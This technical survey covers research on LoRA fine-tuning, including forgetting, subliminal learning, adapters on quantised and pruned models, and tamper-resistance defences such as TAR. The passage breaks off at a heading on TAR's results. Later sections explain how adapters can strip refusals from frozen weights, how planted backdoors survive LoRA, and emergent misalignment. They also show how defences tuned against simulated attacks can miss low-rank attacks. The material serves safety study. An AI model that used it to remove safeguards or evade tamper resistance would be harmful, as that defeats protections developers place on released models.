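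An update of a given size is more likely to create an intruder if it is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose the update has size 10, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its singular value is 10 if it lies in a single direction, but each singular value is about 0.16 if it is spread evenly over 4,096 directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives a formula for how strong the update's largest component must be before an intruder appears, using only the singular values of the original matrix. In the paper's measurements, full-parameter fine-tuning spread the update so widely that its largest component stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

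They tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, some newer than the Llama models above. It predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did equally well, although that requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula was more useful for distinguishing matrices with an intruder from those without. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

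In the same experiments, intruders appeared with rank-256 adapters in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting or are a harmless by-product of whatever does, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each fine-tuned matrix and multiplied its singular value by a number λ between 0 and 1, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like that used in pre-training. The table shows some results for λ = 0.5, as percentage changes from the unaltered fine-tuned model.

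| Model and task | Rank | Test accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, programming | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

Forgetting fell in every case, usually by much more than accuracy did. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength increased forgetting, so the benefit did not come just from making the matrix smaller. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. Most of the forgetting usually remained, though some of that may come from other intruders, since each test changed only one per matrix. The accuracy loss for mathematics at rank 16 was also not negligible.

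Xie and Alanwar controlled for update size more directly. With updates of equal size, matrices above their predicted threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as matrices below it. Limiting the update in each matrix according to its threshold reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model they tested, without hurting performance on the new task.

### Does LoRA forget less because it is small?

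Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA damages a model's other abilities less than full-parameter fine-tuning does, possibly because LoRA also learned less. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same difference in RoBERTa when both methods reached nearly equal accuracy on the new task.

The learning rate can reverse the result. In a series of rank-8 runs on MNLI, higher learning rates gave similar final accuracy but more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than the full-parameter baseline. The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 in these runs. On Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.59, so the evidence for a near-perfect relationship comes from one small model and one task.

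A simple approximation shows why the learning rate matters so much. At the end of pre-training, the loss on pre-training text is close to a minimum, so its gradient is near zero. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore approximate forgetting by the curvature term alone. Along a single direction, this gives

```
rise in loss  ≈  ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²
```

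Moving 0.1 in a direction with curvature 8 raises the loss by 0.04, while the same move in a direction with curvature 800 raises it by 4. Doubling the distance quadruples the increase in both cases. The number of trainable parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a rank-1 update can do a lot of damage if it moves far enough in a high-curvature direction.

Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at different learning rates and saved models at several points during training. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on mathematics, programming and instructions, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics. When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training, they found, for every LoRA model, a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower ones, the opposite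 of what one would expect if training fewer parameters reduced forgetting.

When each method used the learning rate that was best for the new task, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, as Biderman's group had reported. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less. LoRA's apparent advantage therefore seems to depend mostly on where each method's learning rate places it on its own trade-off between learning and forgetting. The evidence for this at 7 billion parameters comes from a single model and task.

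A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still forget. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained repeatedly on MATH had lost about 5.5 percentage points on its earlier tasks by the time its mathematics score peaked.

Results for training on several tasks in a row conflict. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, as each task added intruder dimensions. But in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT's average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and only 0.6% with LoRA. LoRA's final average accuracy was still lower, 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it had evidently learned less. Both studies used small text classifiers,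 and Shuttleworth's team retrained the output layer for each task before testing, so neither settles what would happen in a large language model.

Forgetting can be useful if the base model has a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), full fine-tuning on an ordinary task can overwrite a backdoor, while LoRA often leaves it working. The paper argues that low rank alone does not explain the difference.

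### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also change answers that have no visible connection to the training data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model, usually a copy of the same base model, is trained on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When experimenters then ask for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

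In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 such lists with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and, separately, with full-parameter fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned the animal.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
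| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 2.1 |

The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full-parameter fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA itself produces subliminal learning. Gemma 3 showed the effect too, but Llama 3.1 showed almost none.

They compared the ranks at a single learning rate and set α equal to the rank, so a rank-2 correction initially grows far more slowly than a rank-256 one. The lowest ranks may have failed only because their learning rate was too low. Using a single learning rate would be reasonable with a fixed α.

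*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and students with the lowest-rank adapters picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

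With 500,000 lists, full-parameter fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly, as did every LoRA rank tested. The extra lists mattered more than the extra training steps. At higher ranks, training on 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than training on 25,800 lists twice.

Feng and colleagues hypothesise that constraints on training favour simple solutions. Memorising thousands of unrelated lists takes many separate changes, while adopting the teacher's preference may be one simple change that makes all the lists more likely. In support of this, a penalty on large adapter weights made rank-256 students acquire the preference about as strongly as unpenalised rank-8 students, or more strongly. Their tests mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or religion.

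Their results show how strong the effect can get, not how strong it usually is, because for each rank they reported the learning rate that transferred the preference best without making the student incoherent. A user who tunes for another goal might see a much weaker effect.

Other experiments also show that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students based on Qwen3-VL, which also handles images, trained on 100,000 lists. The effect on their answers changed little between rank 8 and rank 256, and fully fine-tuned students still generated cats more often than the original model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and 10,000 examples. Full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW transferred nothing at any of eight learning rates, but plain gradient descent transferred the preference,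 though more weakly than LoRA did. The claim in the title of Nief's paper is therefore too strong, although low rank does make subliminal learning much easier when there is little data.

A related effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model's answers harmful on other subjects. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks, even though performance on the training task kept improving with rank. Feng's result is a reason to be cautious about such peaks unless the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank. The experimenters also had to quantise the base model to 4 bits above rank 192 to fit it in memory, so the highest ranks differed from the others in precision as well as rank.

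### What freezing guarantees

Freezing keeps the stored base weights unchanged during training. A user who switches off a separate adapter, or subtracts a merged one, gets the original model back, including its knowledge, refusals and any backdoor.

Freezing the base weights does not protect any particular behaviour while the adapter is on. Suppose the first layer of a tiny network multiplies its input by 2, and the second replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies the rest by 5. An input of 1 gives 10. An adapter that adds −3 to the first weight changes it to −1, so the second layer receives −1 and outputs 0. If the second layer's output had been responsible for refusing a request, the adapter would have removed the refusal without changing that layer.

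The same thing happens in real models. Qwen's default system prompt, the instruction placed before each conversation, contains the model's name. Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in this prompt, so all later words, including the answer, were computed with the original weights. The student still showed most of its acquired preference for cats or eagles, because attention carried the altered hidden states to the answer. Switching the adapter on everywhere except at that word removed nearly all of the effect.

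Freezing the base weights also does not limit how much damage an adapter can do. Xie and Alanwar took a rank-256 mathematics adapter for Llama-3.1-8B and scaled its correction by different amounts, leaving the base weights unchanged. They measured prediction error on ordinary text as perplexity, where 1 is perfect. Perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times the strength.

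A low-rank update can also change how the model responds to inputs that don't resemble the training data. Almost any input has at least a small component along the rows of A, and later layers can amplify the resulting change.

Some changes are also easy to miss. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, a rank-32 student mentioned the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt it had seen in training. With no system prompt, the rate was 12.9% and varied little with rank. Neither checking that the base weights are intact nor testing the adapted model under the wrong prompt would reveal the new preference.

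## Training adapters on quantised and pruned base weights

In a LoRA run on a model with 65 billion parameters, the frozen weights take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Engineers can shrink them by quantising, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or by pruning. An adapter trains well with either kind of compressed weights, but merging it into them usually produces a matrix that no longer fits the compressed format.

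### Four-bit storage, 16-bit arithmetic

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained LoRA adapters on a frozen model with 4-bit weights. Four bits can encode 16 values, so QLoRA's storage format, NF4, has 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1, packed more closely near zero, where most trained weights lie. The software splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and rounds the result to the nearest level. It stores a 4-bit code for each weight and the largest absolute value of each block as its scale.

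Suppose the scale is 0.4 and a weight is −0.1. Dividing the weight by the scale gives −0.25, which lies between the levels −0.284 and −0.185. The software rounds it to −0.284, the closer level. Multiplying by 0.4 later gives −0.114, so rounding has changed the weight by 0.014.

A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA quantises the scales as well, which cuts that overhead to 0.127 bits and saves about 3 gigabytes on a 65-billion-parameter model.

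In each training step, QLoRA converts a layer's weights from 4 bits back to 16, multiplies the input by them, and adds the correction from the adapter matrices A and B, which stay at 16 bits. In the backward pass, it converts the weights again to pass gradients to earlier layers, but it computes weight gradients only for A and B, so the 4-bit weights never change. QLoRA therefore reduces storage without reducing arithmetic, since the multiplications still run at 16 bits.

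Dettmers and colleagues reported that fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory. This matches 12 bytes per weight, with two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's running averages. QLoRA needed less than 48 gigabytes, so one professional GPU could fine-tune the model in 24 hours. A 33-billion-parameter model took under 12 hours on a consumer GPU. These figures are from 2023, but they show how little hardware someone needs to fine-tune a large open-weight model, whether to teach it a new task or to remove its refusals.

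For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights took 5,048 megabytes and the adapters 26. Because adapters use so little memory, Dettmers and colleagues put them on every linear layer, and found this necessary to match full fine-tuning. Their comparisons with full fine-tuning were mostly on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the evidence that the method matches it at 65 billion is less direct.

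### Merging means rounding again

To merge an adapter into 4-bit weights, the software must convert them to 16 bits, add the adapter's correction and quantise the sum. If the adapter adds 0.004 to the weight that QLoRA stored as −0.114, the sum is −0.110, or −0.274 after dividing by the scale. The nearest level is still −0.284, so the weight returns to −0.114 and the correction is lost. The correction would have to exceed about 0.02 for the weight to round to the next level.

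The correction disappears because the weight started exactly on a level. If the user instead adds the adapter to the original 16-bit weights and then quantises, the weights start at varying distances from the rounding boundaries. A small shift moves some of them over a boundary, which roughly preserves the average change but adds noise. However, the adapter was trained with the rounded weights, so it may partly compensate for errors that the original weights don't have. Kanda and Hatano nevertheless report in *Post-LoRA Restoration* that merging QLoRA adapters into a higher-precision base can give results comparable to those of ordinary LoRA.

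A 16-bit original may not be available, because some developers publish models directly in 4-bit formats, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested merging adapters into models in such formats. A Llama-3.1-8B model in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, sorted customers' banking questions with 93.0% accuracy while its adapter was separate. After a simple merge, accuracy fell to 55.6%. The largest loss across several tasks and quantising methods was 39 points. Methods that reproduced the merged weights more faithfully tended to erase more of the adaptation, because the closest 4-bit matrix is usually the unadapted one.

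*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) reports that 34% of an adapter's effect survived requantising in an attention matrix and 2% in another matrix. At the model's final output scores, 18% survived. A refusal taught through an adapter could presumably vanish in the same way, so safety tests should cover the merged model, not just the version with a separate adapter.

Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem. In *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, the adapter took up 42 megabytes and added no measurable time per generated token. That system reads a 35-billion-parameter model from a solid-state drive, which may hide any time the adapter adds. Li and colleagues measured a 5.6% increase in the time to process a prompt and a 24% increase in the time to generate tokens, but in only one run.

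### Corrections that fit the 4-bit format

Merging is exact if the format can represent the adapter's change. Many integer formats store a zero-point, an offset shared by all the weights in a group. QA-LoRA restricts the adapter's change to be the same for every weight in a group, so merging changes only the offset and not the integer codes.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains why this doesn't carry over to NF4. On an evenly spaced grid with a fixed scale, a weight stays on the grid if the correction is a whole number of steps. NF4's levels are unevenly spaced, so a correction that moves one weight to another level may leave a different weight between levels. *LoTA-QAF* (2025), which is unrelated to the lottery-ticket method LoTA, uses an evenly spaced grid and builds its adapters from −1, 0 and 1 so that the merged weights stay on the grid. According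 to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), IntLoRA achieves the same for image generators by using integer factors.

Another option is to round during training. In each forward pass, the software adds the adapter's correction to the base weights, rounds the sum to 4 bits and uses the rounded weights, so the adapter learns changes that survive rounding. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop training, so the backward pass treats rounding as if it had changed nothing. Li and colleagues call their version QAT-LoRA and found that merging lowered its score by at most 0.2 points. Merging reproduces the trained model only if it uses the same rounding rule as training.

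Scale-QLoRA, the paper's own method, freezes the codes and trains a low-rank correction to the scales. For example, a block with codes 1, −2, 0.5 and 3 and a scale of 0.08 holds the weights 0.08, −0.16, 0.04 and 0.24. Raising the scale to 0.09 changes them to 0.09, −0.18, 0.045 and 0.27. Merging overwrites only the scale. The scales have only 8 bits, so training has to round them too. Without this rounding during training, merging lowered the score by 27.5 points.

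The restriction is severe, because the weights in a block can only grow or shrink together. Yet Li and colleagues at the cloud company Crusoe found no consistent accuracy difference between Scale-QLoRA and QAT-LoRA on four models, two with more than 100 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter model, each QAT-LoRA training step took 3.9 times as long as a Scale-QLoRA step. But Scale-QLoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate. A rate that gave 92.4% on the banking questions gave 18.6% on a similar test, and the researchers had to stop training early to get good results on both.

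### How pruning chooses weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its inputs, and removes those with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.1 with inputs around 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.5 with inputs around 2 scores 1, so magnitude pruning would remove the first and Wanda would remove the second. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, using the curvature of the error in each layer's output.

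Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, but language models have a few hidden features with very large values, and small weights attached to them can be essential. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) pruned half the weights of OPT-30B, an older Meta model. Its average score on seven tests fell from 55.1% to 36.4% with magnitude pruning, 53.2% with Wanda and 54.0% with SparseGPT.

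All three can remove weights anywhere in a matrix, but GPUs gain little speed from scattered zeros. The 2:4 pattern allows at most two nonzero weights in every group of four neighbours in a row. Recent Nvidia GPUs can store just those two and their positions, and skip the other multiplications. *SPP* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements by Wanda's developers in which linear layers ran about 1.6 times as fast. A whole pass through LLaMA-7B sped up less, from 312 to 251 milliseconds, because the model also does work outside those layers.

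The 2:4 pattern lowers accuracy more than freely placed zeros do because it forces two zeros into every group of four weights. LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven tests before pruning. After SparseGPT pruned it to 50% sparsity, it averaged 55.1% with freely placed zeros and 49.7% with the 2:4 pattern.

### How an adapter fills the zeros

Here is a 4-by-4 matrix in the 2:4 pattern, with a rank-1 correction that includes its scale:

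```
      | 2  1  0  0 |          | 1 |                         | 1  1  2  1 |
W  =  | 0  3  1  0 |    BA =  | 2 |  x  [ 1  1  2  1 ]  =   | 2  2  4  2 |
      | 1  0  2  0 |          | 1 |                         | 1  1  2  1 |
      | 0  0  1  2 |          | 1 |                         | 1  1  2  1 |
```

The mask M has a 1 wherever W is nonzero. M⊙BA, the entry-by-entry product, keeps the correction in those places and deletes it elsewhere. The two ways of merging give

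```
W + BA                  W + M⊙BA

| 3  2  2  1 |          | 3  2  0  0 |
| 2  5  5  2 |          | 0  5  5  0 |
| 2  1  4  1 |          | 2  0  4  0 |
| 1  1  3  3 |          | 0  0  3  3 |
```

Adding the adapter's update to the pruned weights leaves a matrix with no zeros, so the hardware can't skip anything. Applying the pruning mask to the merged matrix keeps the sparsity pattern but changes the output. In a 4 × 4 example, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (8, 14, 8, 8) without the mask and (5, 10, 6, 6) with it. If the adapter was trained without the mask, training optimised the unmasked output.

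Zimmer and colleagues pruned half the weights of several models and tested how scores change when LoRA's correction is masked to keep the pruned weights at zero. OPT-13B averaged 50.9% with a separate, unmasked adapter, 47.4% when they masked the correction after training, and 49.7% when they applied the mask throughout training. They suggest that ordinary LoRA partly learns to fill in the pruned entries, and that masking afterwards removes those changes. On LLaMA-2-7B, masking after training made almost no difference, with a score of 56.0% against 56.1% for the separate adapter. Masking throughout training gave 55.7%.

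### Why a masked adapter usually has high rank

In the example, BA has rank 1 but M⊙BA has rank 4, the maximum. Each entry of BA is one number from B times one number from A, so M⊙BA is the mask M with its rows multiplied by the numbers in B and its columns by the numbers in A. Multiplying rows and columns by nonzero numbers doesn't change a matrix's rank, so M⊙BA has the same rank as M.

At higher ranks, the masked correction is a sum of r such matrices:

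```
M⊙(BA)  =  D(b₁) M D(a₁)  +  …  +  D(bᵣ) M D(aᵣ)
```

where bₖ is a column of B, aₖ is a row of A, and D(·) places a list of numbers on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. An irregular mask on a large square matrix usually has nearly full rank. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can therefore produce a masked correction with a rank near 4,096. A mask that only removes whole rows, as in SafeEvo, is an exception and never raises the rank.

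High rank doesn't make the adapter much more flexible. At 50% sparsity, its 8,192 trainable parameters still determine about 8.4 million surviving entries, so training cannot set those entries independently.

The difference between the merged and original weights no longer has low rank, although its surviving entries still match those of a low-rank matrix. A pruned model's mask is easy to find because the pruned weights are zero, but untrained weights that keep random values can't be identified this way.

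### Training with the mask applied

Training LoRA with a mask takes more computing resources, because the software has to build the whole product BA, mask it and add it to W.

*SQFT* (Muñoz, Yuan and Jain, 2024) does this. According to *LoRS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simple implementation also keeps the mask and the adapted matrix in memory until the backward pass, then computes a full gradient for the matrix. LoRA normally avoids both steps.

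SPP multiplies the base weights by trained factors instead of adding to them, so pruned weights stay zero. It changes each weight w to w(1 + sβα), where s is a fixed scale and β is shared by all weights in a row. The rows are divided into r bands, and α is shared by the weights in one column of one band. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with r = 16, SPP trains 69,632 parameters, about half as many as LoRA at rank 16. However, each change is proportional to the weight itself, so weights near zero hardly move.

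LoRS uses the same masked sum as SQFT but discards the adapted matrix after the forward pass and rebuilds it when needed. It also leaves out the mask when computing the gradients of A and B, which lets it multiply by the thin matrices first and avoid computing the full gradient. In tests on Llama-3-8B, LoRS trained 40% faster than a memory-saving version of SPP while using the same amount of memory, and it used 40% less memory than SQFT at the same speed.

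Zimmer and colleagues measured the slowdown from masking on OPT-2.7B. Full retraining processed 3,500 tokens per second and ordinary LoRA processed 5,300. A simple masked adapter was slower than full retraining, at 3,000 tokens per second, and an optimised version reached 4,700.

### How much accuracy comes back

Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on models that SparseGPT had pruned to the 2:4 pattern. The table shows the models' average accuracy on seven tests after training on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, or half a billion tokens of general text.

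| | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3-8B, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 59.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Pruned, no training | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| SPP | 55.3 | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| SQFT | 53.9 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| LoRS | 56.3 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

LoRS did best, but even on Llama-3-8B with Alpaca it recovered only 55% of the performance lost to pruning. Its lead over the other methods may depend on tuning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues give one learning rate for the Alpaca runs, 0.00002, while Lu and colleagues had trained SPP on 7-billion-parameter models at 0.004. If Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran SPP at the lower rate, it was probably undertrained. LoRS also initialises one factor from the first gradient, which can speed up early learning. With more data, the three methods finished within a point of each other.

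Pruning half of Llama-3-8B's weights lowers its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, even after SQFT's adapter training. Pruning with Wanda cut the score from 50.0% to 12.5%, and training a masked adapter on GSM8K raised it to 52.5%. This is higher than the original model's score, but the original had no such training. A model with 30% of its weights pruned reached 61.2% after the same treatment, so pruning half the weights lowered the trained model's score by at least 8.7 points. At 70% sparsity the score was 24.9%, with the steepest fall between 60% and 70%.

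Those scores come from a version of SQFT that trains several ranks at once and then picks among them. With a fixed rank, masked and unmasked adapters both scored 50.6% at 50% sparsity, so the mask itself did not reduce accuracy.

Muñoz and colleagues also combined pruning with 4-bit storage. The table gives their methods' resource use for Llama-3-8B on a single 32-gigabyte GPU and accuracy on GSM8K at 50% sparsity.

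| Base and adapter | Storage | Training memory | Steps per second | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, separate | 16.33 GB | 30 GiB | 0.3 | 52.2 |
| 16-bit, masked and merged | 16.07 GB | 30 GiB | 0.2 | 52.5 |
| 4-bit, separate | 6.00 GB | 21 GiB | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 4-bit, masked and merged | 5.74 GB | 30 GiB | 0.2 | 50.2 |

The 16-bit models take about 16 gigabytes, the same as an unpruned model, so the files evidently store the zeros like any other number. Pruning saves space only if the file format omits the zeros. The merged 4-bit model is the smallest, but training it loses QLoRA's memory saving because the software has to keep the 16-bit pruned weights in memory. At every step, it adds the correction to those weights and rounds the sum.

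### Storing a sparse part and a low-rank part

Some methods make the separate low-rank part a permanent component of the compressed model. They approximate a trained matrix W by S + L, where S is sparse and L has low rank. *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM* (2026) puts the largest entries of W in S and builds L from the strongest singular directions of the remainder. The idea is that a few very large weights would distort a low-rank approximation, so the remainder should be easier to compress.

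*3BASiL* (2026) chooses the two parts together, one layer at a time, by minimising

```
‖ XW − X(S + L) ‖²  +  λ ‖ W − (S + L) ‖²
```

The rows of X are sample inputs. The first term measures the error in the layer's outputs, the second measures the error in its weights, and λ sets the balance between them.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a 2:4 sparse part with 16-bit values takes about 16.8 megabytes, plus 2.1 for the positions of the nonzero values. A rank-64 part adds 1.0 megabyte, bringing the total to about 20 megabytes, compared with 33.6 for the dense matrix. The low-rank part adds only about 6% to the multiplications, but running two more small operations can increase the running time by more than that. *SALR* reduces this overhead by joining several adapters into one larger multiplication. A user can therefore add a rank-16 adapter for a new task to the rank-64 repair and run them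 together at rank 80.

### What a low-rank correction can restore

A low-rank correction can undo pruning only to the extent that the deleted weights resemble a low-rank matrix. Suppose pruning removes four weights of 0.1 from the diagonal of a 4-by-4 matrix. The deleted part has four equally strong directions, so the best rank-1 correction removes only a quarter of the squared error. *SALR* proves that the best rank-r correction always removes at least a share r/n of the squared error in an n-by-n matrix. At rank 64 and n = 4,096, that guarantees only 1.6%. Real deleted weights may be concentrated in fewer directions than this worst case, but small weights scattered over a matrix are unlikely to be close to low rank.

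The model's outputs matter more than its weights. If a layer's inputs mostly lie along a few directions, correcting the weights along those directions can remove most of the output error, even if most of the weight error remains. Zimmer and colleagues found that retraining very few parameters can undo most of the damage from pruning. They pruned OPT-2.7B to 50% sparsity by magnitude, which raised its perplexity from 12.5 to 265. Retraining only the biases, 0.034% of the parameters, lowered it to 16.6, compared with 15.8 for masked adapters and 15.6 for full retraining. At 70% sparsity, retraining the biases was no longer enough and left perplexity at 37.2, compared with 25.6 for masked adapters.

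*Compression Trinity* (2026) adds low-rank adapters while training sparse models, and reports that including them in only the last 1% of steps is enough to recover accuracy. Accuracy still fell as sparsity rose.

Knowledge is harder to restore after pruning than general language ability. Lu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-30B to the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT, then retrained it with SPP on Alpaca. Retraining raised the model's average on seven mostly common-sense tests from 58.8% to 63.7%, recovering about three-quarters of the drop from the original 65.4%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, the score rose from 43.8% to 49.0%, recovering only about a third of the drop from 58.6%. Alpaca's short instructions probably contain few of the facts that MMLU tests, so the adapter could relearn little of what pruning had removed.

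## Why defences built against full-parameter training can miss low-rank updates

Full-parameter fine-tuning can reach every set of weights that LoRA can, so a safeguard that withstood every possible full-parameter update would also withstand LoRA. But no safeguard trained into the weights can do this, because full-parameter fine-tuning can also reach the weights of the same model without the safeguard.

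Defences are meant only to make an attacker's likely training runs fail, or take so long that the attacker gives up. The usual method is to simulate some of those runs during safety training and adjust the released weights until the simulated runs go badly. Whether this also stops LoRA depends on how similar a LoRA run is to the simulated ones.

### Starting points and paths

The model's architecture and the attacker's data determine the attacker's loss at every setting of the weights. A developer can't change those losses, but can choose the weights the attacker starts from.

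Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the developer releases it with both at 0. The attacker's loss is (a + b − 6)², except in a flat patch where both weights are between 1.5 and 2.5. The loss is constant there, so the gradient is zero and training stops. Here are three runs of plain gradient descent:

| Weights trained | Learning rate | Path of (a, b) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.05 | (0.6, 0.6), (1.08, 1.08), (1.46, 1.46), (1.77, 1.77) | stuck in the patch |
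| Both | 0.25 | (3, 3) | loss of 0 after one step |
| Only a | 0.05 | (0.6, 0), (1.14, 0), and so on towards (6, 0) | loss approaches 0 |

A developer who simulated only the first run would think the model was safe, but the second run jumps over the patch and the third goes around it. Although (6, 0) is a possible result when both weights can change, gradient descent from (0, 0) never reaches it, because it always changes a and b by the same amount.

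### How a LoRA path differs

At rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, LoRA's first step keeps on average only about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length, or 1/16 of its length. Under plain gradient descent, the first LoRA step is therefore about 86 degrees from the full-parameter step. To lower the loss by the same small amount, LoRA has to move the matrix about 16 times as far, almost entirely perpendicular to the full-parameter step.

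The two paths may become more similar later because training also changes A, but the intruder dimensions in many LoRA models show that the final weights still differ.

Adam also behaves differently under LoRA. In full-parameter training it keeps running averages for each weight, but in LoRA it keeps them for each entry of A and B, and each entry affects a whole column or row of the weight matrix. A full-parameter run and a LoRA run could therefore reach the same weights and the same gradient and still take different next steps. LoRA users also typically choose a learning rate about ten times higher than they would for full-parameter training.

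Work on image classifiers also suggests that resistance depends on where the released weights lie. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has learned. The distance between the weights before and after unlearning predicted how well the model resisted relearning what was removed. So did linear mode connectivity, which is whether the model keeps working along the straight line between two sets of weights.

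### How TAR simulates an attack

The best-known defence of this kind for language models is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), presented at ICLR in April 2025. In their main experiments, they tried to keep the model from answering questions about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity, even after hostile fine-tuning.

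TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For dangerous subjects, TAR scrambles what the model computes about the subject by training it to replace its internal states on restricted text with fixed random vectors, one for each kind of token. The model also learns to keep predicting harmless text as usual.

The second stage runs for 750 rounds. In each round, the software copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At several points along this simulated run, it measures how well the safeguard is holding and calculates how to change the original weights so that it holds better. It then discards the copy and updates the original weights.

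If θ stands for the current weights and Δ for the change made by the simulated attack, the update is

```
θ  ←  θ − η ( λ₁ g₁ + λ₂ g₂ )

g₁ = gradient of the resistance loss, measured at θ + Δ
g₂ = gradient of the retain loss, measured at θ
```

where η is the learning rate and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For example, suppose a weight is 3 and the simulated attack moves it to 5, where the resistance loss has a gradient of 4. With η = 0.1, λ₁ = 1 and no retain loss, TAR changes the original weight from 3 to 2.6. This is an approximation, because it treats the attack as a fixed shift of +2, although an attack starting from 2.6 might move the weight by a different amount. An exact calculation would have to trace gradients back through all 64 steps.

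The resistance loss, often called the outer loss because it surrounds the simulated training, differs from the loss that the attacker minimises. For the dangerous subjects, it rewards high entropy, which means the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. An earlier method, MLAC, tries to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of that, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. The model was hard to train only at the beginning, which doesn't help if the attacker keeps going. With the entropy loss, the defence eventually held at every step of the simulated run.

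The retain loss preserves the model's other abilities. It combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal states on that text.

The team used a different resistance loss for safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Minimizing this loss makes the attacked model more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

### What TAR achieved

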